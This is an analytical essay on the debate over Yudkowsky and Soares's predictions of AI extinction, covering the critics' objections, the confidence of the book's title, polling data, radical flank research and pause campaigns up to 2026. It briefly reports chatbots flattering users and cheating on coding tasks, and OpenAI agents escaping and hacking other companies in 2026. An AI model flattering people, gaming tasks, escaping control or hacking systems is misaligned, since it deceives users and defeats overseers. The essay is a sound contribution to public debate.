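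Bensinger thought the exact probability mattered much less than agreement on policy. If MacAskill accepted that the situation was crazy, that the labs were irresponsible and that governments might need to slow or stop them, it mattered little to MIRI whether he put the risk at 20 to 50% or far higher. Buck Shlegeris agreed that those weaker claims were what mattered for decisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares had built their book around a much stronger claim, which he thought they had failed to justify, and he considered it reasonable for reviewers to respond to the claim the book emphasized.

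Near-certainty of extinction still affects the case for a halt, because people who hold that view usually also believe smaller measures won't work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20%, that MacAskill's mixture of measures would cut it to 10%, and that a halt would cut it to 5%. The halt would lower the risk by only 5 percentage points more than the mixture, which might not justify the halt's drawbacks. If the risk were instead 95%, and the mixture would cut it to 90% and the halt to 25%, the difference would be 65 points. MacAskill accepted that someone could consistently believe in a 10% risk that only a moratorium could reduce, but said he knew nobody who did.

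MacAskill also worried that people who hear extinction predicted with certainty might conclude that a ban lasting decades will never happen and give up on the problem, as he thinks some have with climate change. In 2024 he had tried to interest someone who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled the philanthropic money going to AI safety. This person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI and was annoyed to keep hearing what they considered such a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that the TIME essay was a big factor. His example of harm is more concrete than most critics have offered, but the link to the essay is a guess, and the person apparently objected to the demand to stop AI rather than to the stated odds of extinction.

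### Could anything prove the prediction wrong?

Barnett and colleagues, the three founders of Mechanize, objected more to how Yudkowsky and Soares reached their number than to the number itself. They wrote that the pair offer parables and analogies instead of evidence, and that their theory explains each new fact only after it is known. The book's website cites cases such as chatbots flattering users, cheating on programming tasks and praising Hitler as evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues pointed out that people do all of these things.

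They compared suspecting AI to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. Likewise, millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting mass murder.

This overlooks how much more people know about coworkers who bring cookies than about superintelligence. They are human themselves and have met thousands of other people, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. One commenter argued that some kinds of deception may not appear until an AI is very capable, so their absence from weaker models proves little. Another thought the question of alien drives was a distraction, because a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous for everyone else.

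Barnett and colleagues also call the theory unfalsifiable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it would most naturally predict murderous plots that nobody has observed. If the friendly behavior of current AIs counts against the theory, then the theory is at least partly testable. Their best point is that Yudkowsky and Soares seldom say beforehand what they would expect to see if they were wrong. That is a good reason to distrust a figure like 99%, but not to believe that the risk is low, since a poorly tested theory can still be true.

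They also question the sharp line the book draws between the time before an AI can kill everyone and the time after. They note that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, yet it is far too weak to conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle ground, where people can notice problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on their website with a story about young dragons that will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. The comparison works only if nobody can tame the dragons while they are young, which is the point the two sides dispute.

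### The case for the title

In *The title is reasonable*, Raymond Arnold (2025) defended Yudkowsky and Soares against the charge that they had broken a norm of honest discussion. He thought their book's title was "probably true" and, though less confident than they were, considered their confidence reasonable given what they knew and believed. Mowshowitz was more critical, writing that they "are indeed overconfident". He still thought they should state their actual belief, and that their arguments did not depend on the excess confidence. In his view, a striking claim starts a conversation in which others can reject the full version and accept a related one.

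Both defenses support Yudkowsky and Soares's sincerity more than the title's accuracy. If a guide tells hikers "if you eat that mushroom, you will die", they will assume the guide is far more than 60% sure. If the title is "probably true" in Arnold's sense, extinction is likely, but the title's wording expresses near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares can honestly use that wording because they are that sure, but someone who is 60% sure would overstate their own view by repeating the title without comment.

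Piper remained uncertain whether developers could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep people alive, and thought the authors had proved "a fair bit less" than they stated. But Piper also thought that rushing ahead despite this uncertainty was insane and that nobody should be building superintelligence. The review illustrates Yudkowsky's attitude with an airplane. If you think it has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it before you ask engineers to investigate. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms likewise disputed a philosophy blogger's case for lower odds but credited the blogger with getting "the most important part right".

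### The worry about crying wolf

In 2023, a forum reader worried that a few years without disaster would make the next alarm easy to ignore. A LessWrong commenter instead expected that if something truly frightening happened, people would remember who had warned them and who had laughed. By December 2026, developers had built models far more capable than GPT-4, and nothing close to extinction had followed.

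This does not refute the title. Two people who both expected superintelligence in 2035 would both have expected to be alive in 2026, even if one was 99% sure that it would kill everyone and the other was 99% sure that it would not. Being alive in 2026 therefore gives neither a reason to change their mind about superintelligence.

Survival so far does count against anyone who expected a disaster soon after GPT-4. Someone who gave each of the next five generations of models a 20% chance of killing everyone would have put the chance of surviving all five at 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while someone who thought all five were harmless would have put it at 100%. Surviving all five therefore favors the second view by about three to one. Yudkowsky gave no such figures in TIME, but he wrote that a lab might cross a critical line without noticing, and he described fear that a particular little girl would not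 live to grow up. A reader could reasonably have understood this as a warning about the next few years.

Yudkowsky also once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Collier objected that models had spent plenty of time there. Jeffrey Ladish agreed that the prediction had turned out "quite wrong", in a response that otherwise criticized Collier's review. He thought AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman might therefore help with alignment research. Mowshowitz called the extra time a major source of hope, though he expected it to last years rather than decades.

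An older prediction of Yudkowsky's also failed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to discount his certainty, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the risk is 10%, since many people with different records also take the risk seriously.

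The escapes and hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 gave each side some evidence. People survived and could study what had gone wrong, as those who expect gradual progress had predicted. But the developers had failed to control agents much weaker than a superintelligence.

In October 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, judged that the present risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore less reassuring than it would be if it resulted from successful alignment.

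That judgment weakens the argument that several safe years show the warnings were wrong. If the models' limited ability is the main thing keeping the risk low, the risk will rise as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. The judgment does not, however, support a prediction of near-certain extinction.

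## Addressing the public: reach, opinion and mass campaigns

The arguments over candor and confidence rest largely on guesses about how the public and governments respond to a blunt warning. Yudkowsky was guessing too. The day after the TIME essay appeared, he told an interviewer that he had thought governments very unlikely to adopt the kind of treaty it called for, but that friends kept telling him people outside the tech industry saw it differently. A White House briefing, several years of polls and a few experiments provide a check on some of these guesses.

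### The question at the White House

On March 30, 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre's daily briefing. He started with the pause letter, according to the official transcript, The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had already addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and that a "comprehensive process" on the risks was under way.

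Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI, who had warned that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die." Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the expert as Yudkowsky. Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, and she told him his delivery was "quite something". He said the warning sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process and that the administration had seen the letter. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said they were taking the subject very seriously, and soon thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic" and asked about an American journalist in Russian custody.

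The essay reached the White House within a day but did not visibly change Jean-Pierre's answer. She used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times, starting before Doocy had mentioned MIRI, and the policy she pointed to was five months old. When asked about extinction, she talked about the letter.

Mowshowitz could not tell at the time whether the essay's boldest sentences had drawn this attention, and the exchange provides some evidence. Doocy quoted the prediction of extinction and mentioned the indefinite pause, but left out the airstrikes and the risk of nuclear war. Those passages may have brought the essay to his notice, but he didn't need them to make his question dramatic, which slightly strengthens the case for an essay without them.

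### One reader's test on four friends

The Effective Altruism Forum member who showed the essay to four friends chose smart, reasonable people who lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area and were not involved in effective altruism or AI work. The member had discussed AI risk with only one of them before, and so doubted that they were just being agreeable. The friends also saw the summary of their reactions.

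The two who found gaps in the argument still wanted safeguards or a drastic slowdown, though neither of these is an indefinite worldwide ban.

The member admitted that four such friends do not represent TIME's readers. The test also had no comparison group that read the pause letter or a calmer article, so it cannot show whether Yudkowsky's bluntness helped. It recorded what the friends thought soon after reading, not what they remembered a month later. The member had already argued in the thread that the essay would probably not alienate people, which could have affected the choice of friends or the summary. The test still counts against the strong fear that outsiders would read the essay and dismiss the whole subject.

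Another member was surprised by how far the essay had spread and began to hope for far more investment in alignment, partly because Jeff Bezos had just started following Yudkowsky on Twitter. Following someone takes almost no effort, so this shows little more than attention.

### The 46% poll

In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. Critics pointed out that an earlier question in the same poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", words from the pause letter that might have frightened people.

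YouGov therefore ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from April 7 to 11. It moved the question about a pause to the end, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. The result was again 46%. Among adults under 30 it was 60%, twice the share among people 65 and older. Frequent users of AI tools were more worried than people who never used them. Only 10% of respondents thought it impossible for AI to end humanity.

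Mowshowitz, who cited the 46% in his defense of the essay, thought it was common sense that people even somewhat concerned that an activity will end human life would want less of it. But "somewhat concerned" can mean only slight worry, and a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. AI came fifth on YouGov's list, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each. The answers were also inconsistent, since only 43% were concerned about humanity ending at all, fewer than the 46% who were concerned that AI would end it. Naming a danger evidently makes people more likely to say it concerns them.

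The question is also ambiguous. Someone may answer "very concerned" because they think AI is likely to cause extinction, or because extinction would be terrible even if it is unlikely. The 46% therefore shows that many Americans were open to the warning in April 2023, but not that they shared Yudkowsky's expectations.

### Did the essay widen the Overton window?

Both polls came after GPT-4, the pause letter and the essay, so they provide no baseline for judging whether the essay increased public concern. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* opens as a response to the letter "published today", and Doocy asked about the two together, so any measure of the essay's effect would include some of the letter's. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in May 2023 then brought the subject to an even wider audience.

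Later polls at least show whether the concern lasted. YouGov asked the question again that November (YouGov, 2023), the following year (YouGov, 2024), and twice in 2025.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

These numbers do not fit well with either the claim that blunt advocates widened the Overton window or the claim that advancing AI did. If the essay raised public concern, the effect had faded within two years. AI improved enormously over the same period, yet concern fell, so better models do not automatically raise public concern. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares cannot have caused the rise between March and June 2025, because it came out later, although MIRI had begun to promote it in May. The rise of 6 points is also only just larger than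 chance might produce, given the June poll's margin of error of about 4 points.

The Overton window among politicians, however, can shift while public concern stays level, and it clearly did shift. Reporters laughed at the idea of an indefinite pause in March 2023, but by September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. The essay may have contributed by publishing the demand early, but Sanders could have arrived at the idea without it after watching three years of progress in AI.

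Zvi Mowshowitz, defending the book, noted that demands far outside the Overton window have often succeeded eventually, for good causes such as the abolition of slavery and for bad ones such as communism and fascism. But people have forgotten most of the extreme demands that failed, so these well-known successes do not show how often such demands succeed.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum went further and argued that almost nobody can steer the window on purpose, because doing so requires predicting how allies, opponents and journalists will react to the speaker and to one another. In this account, many effective altruists spent years softening their message to prepare the public, and then a technological shock made everyone interested in AI almost overnight. The contributor admitted that this account relied on hindsight. If the argument is right, it undercuts both the colleagues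 who were sure the essay would close the window and anyone who was sure it would open it.

### The radical flank effect

The essay could have mattered through what social scientists call the *radical flank effect*, in which the extreme part of a movement can change how people see the moderate part. The effect is positive when moderates look more reasonable by contrast, or when officials have a reason to deal with them before the radicals grow stronger. Yudkowsky's critics feared a negative effect in 2023, in which people blame the whole movement for its extremists. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate Black organizations in the American civil rights movement grew in the 1960s as more radical ones became prominent.

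Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in 2022 in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants. They gave everyone the same description of the moderate faction and varied the description of the other faction. Participants supported the moderates more when the other faction was radical, because the moderates then seemed less radical. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not.

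Yudkowsky's agenda was radical, but his tactic was a magazine article. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that his demand made milder proposals more popular, though they don't show that it made them less popular either.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This is a correlation, and other climate news could have influenced both.

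The slogan "Defund the Police" suggests that radical demands can also backfire. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, some activists hoped the slogan would make moderate reforms, such as moving some police money to social services, look like a compromise. Opponents attached it to Democratic candidates generally, including many who rejected it, and it was unpopular even among Black voters who supported the reforms. A defender could say that the slogan's users meant it, and that asking for less would have misrepresented them. MIRI makes the same argument for candor. It is a good reason to say what one believes, but candor does not stop opponents from choosing what the public hears.

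### Experiments on warnings about AI

Few experiments have tested warnings about AI itself. In three online experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others covered its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, which remained the larger worry. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems.

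YouGov's second poll in April 2023 included a smaller experiment, in which people were randomly assigned one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who feared "profound risks", and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With only about 330 people for each wording, differences this small could easily be chance.

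Most people who supported a pause therefore seem not to have needed a warning. But neither experiment compared "everyone will die" with "there is a serious chance that everyone will die", or a demand for a worldwide halt with a demand for safety tests. Those comparisons would settle much of the argument between advocates of a halt and critics of the messaging, and would not be hard to run.

### Mass campaigns in 2025

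The TIME essay asked governments to act but did not ask readers to do anything. In 2025 the advocates began to organize. In May, Soares asked LessWrong readers to preorder the book, since early orders help a title reach the bestseller lists. The book's website also invites people to pledge to march in Washington, D.C., if 100,000 others make the same promise. MIRI had decided the previous year not to organize protests, and the pledge went slightly further than that. The condition spares people from joining a very small march, but it also means that no march takes place unless enough people sign.

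Other groups were already protesting. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, holds legal demonstrations and lobbies politicians. Stop AI, a smaller American group, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In September 2025, the month the book came out, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If AI activism has a radical flank of the kind Simpson and colleagues tested, it is more likely Stop AI than Yudkowsky.

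In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, published a new statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Like Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium, the prohibition had no fixed end, but the statement named conditions for lifting it and did not mention chips, inspections or airstrikes.

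Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, said that one purpose was to make a division in the safety community visible. He described two camps:

- Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that competition between companies or with China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own side had better build it first. They tend to favor voluntary commitments.
- Camp B wants nobody to race. Its members expect loss of control, tyranny or extinction, and favor binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts have approved them.

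Both camps, including chief executives, had signed the sentence on extinction risk in 2023. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. He also mentioned an employee of one top company who would have signed but feared for their career. He suggested that people in that position make another conditional promise, to sign if a certain number of colleagues did.

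The test is fair for chief executives, but it sorts everyone else less well. A person may decline to sign because they doubt that a ban would work, and still not want a race. After Tegmark's post, a forum member complained that most of effective altruism belonged to Camp A. Another replied with an informal poll of 39 forum users. Thirteen percent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause at once, and only 5% wanted to accelerate in a safe American lab. More than half of the answers fell between the two camps, with 21% wanting a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred and 31% preferring other regulation. The first member objected, reasonably, that no large donors or representatives of the main institutions had taken part, and that they have most of the influence.

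Critics also noted that the statement lacked a legal definition of superintelligence. Tegmark replied that experts can work out definitions once the political will exists, as they did with child pornography, which lawmakers agreed to ban before they settled who counts as a child. But in that case people broadly agreed on what they wanted to forbid. Much of the dispute over superintelligence is about which training runs come dangerously close to it, so a person can sign the statement without accepting any particular limit.

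### Polarization and badly designed bans

A mass campaign could turn AI into a party issue, with about half the country opposing whatever the other half wanted. By late 2026 there were mild signs of this. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a September survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a wide gap but a majority in both parties. Similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

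Early in 2026, a slightly different question had produced a smaller gap between the parties. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reported that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. After three years of warnings, concern about extinction was still not limited to one party.

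The second worry is that a campaign succeeds and produces a bad ban. Critics on the forums have described several ways this could happen:

- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Companies put their effort into paperwork instead of reducing risk.
- The work moves underground, or to less careful developers and less cooperative countries.
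- An exception for national security hands the work to the military.
- Countries sign an agreement and some of them cheat.

A defender of a pause replied that most of these are failures to get a pause and don't justify going faster. That is true but doesn't help much, because a government that has passed a bad ban may believe it has dealt with the problem. The essay's own terms, which allow no military exception and call for force against violators, would prevent some of these failures, but they are also the reason the proposal was so hard to accept.

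The objection about timing deserves more weight. Society may get only one chance at a pause, and a pause would be most useful just before AI begins to greatly accelerate AI research. The same defender conceded that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but thought this unlikely of one in 2026. Other supporters argued that campaigners have to start years ahead, because a treaty needs monitoring, negotiations, governments that believe in it and a public that cares. Asking for a pause, they said, helps to build all of these even while governments refuse.

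Campaigners could also call for a pause that begins when a warning sign appears, which 21% of the forum users preferred. This would save the one chance for the right moment, and it might keep the support of people who think a halt today is premature. But Yudkowsky could not rely on such a pause, because he believes a lab may cross the critical threshold without anyone noticing.

### September 2026

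Many people first heard of p(doom) in September 2026. Jacob Coxon accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Many people took the post for a terrible gaffe, or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

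Hubinger's 10% estimate is far below Yudkowsky's, yet it caused much more alarm than the TIME essay had. So a warning does not have to predict certain death to get through to the public. Axios explained the reaction by comparing Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison depends on the fact that Hubinger, like Coxon, was describing his own employer, whereas Yudkowsky had never worked for the companies he warned about. Coxon and Hubinger also spoke soon after AI agents had escaped from OpenAI and hacked other companies, so the danger was easier to imagine than in 2023.

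The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on September 16 that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, compared with YouGov's 43% in June 2025. Some of that 30-point gap comes from wording, because more people will agree to Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten human survival" than to YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race". But 38% told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned, more than twice the share in the YouGov poll, and the wording probably does not account for all of that difference.

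When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which was Yudkowsky's fear.

Concern about extinction also did not make AI a leading political issue, at least before September. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, so only about 2% did both. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's theory that people will demand drastic action once they understand that their children will die. Perhaps most of the 27% did not really believe their answer, expected extinction to be far off, or thought that politicians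 could do nothing about it.

### How close is this to the 2023 demand?

More Americans want to slow AI than to stop it, which is also the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 18. When a Quinnipiac poll offered four choices for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The poll also found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development.

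Ortutay and Sanders (2026) noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that company leaders had also begun to ask for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

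| | What would stop | For how long | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME essay, 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Worldwide, by force if necessary |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Not specified |
| The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, 2026 | Development of powerful AI | Until someone can evaluate its safety | United States |
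| Amodei's outline, 2026 | Training the government judges too risky, and the use of a much stronger model to build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days between models | Leading AI companies |

Amodei's outline shares two ideas with the essay, that governments should be able to stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model, and that companies cannot be trusted to hold back while they compete. Otherwise the two differ greatly, since Amodei opposes a general pause and expects development to continue. A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the six months that Yudkowsky thought in 2023 would not fix the problem.

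The 30% who would stop development are the part of the public closest to Yudkowsky's position, but they may not be very close to it. Evaluating whether a system is safe could take a few months, while Yudkowsky expected that making one safe would take decades. Quinnipiac also asked only about companies in the United States, so the answers do not show how many people would support a worldwide ban or a strike on a country that broke it.

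President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Voters seem to give that argument less weight than he does. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.
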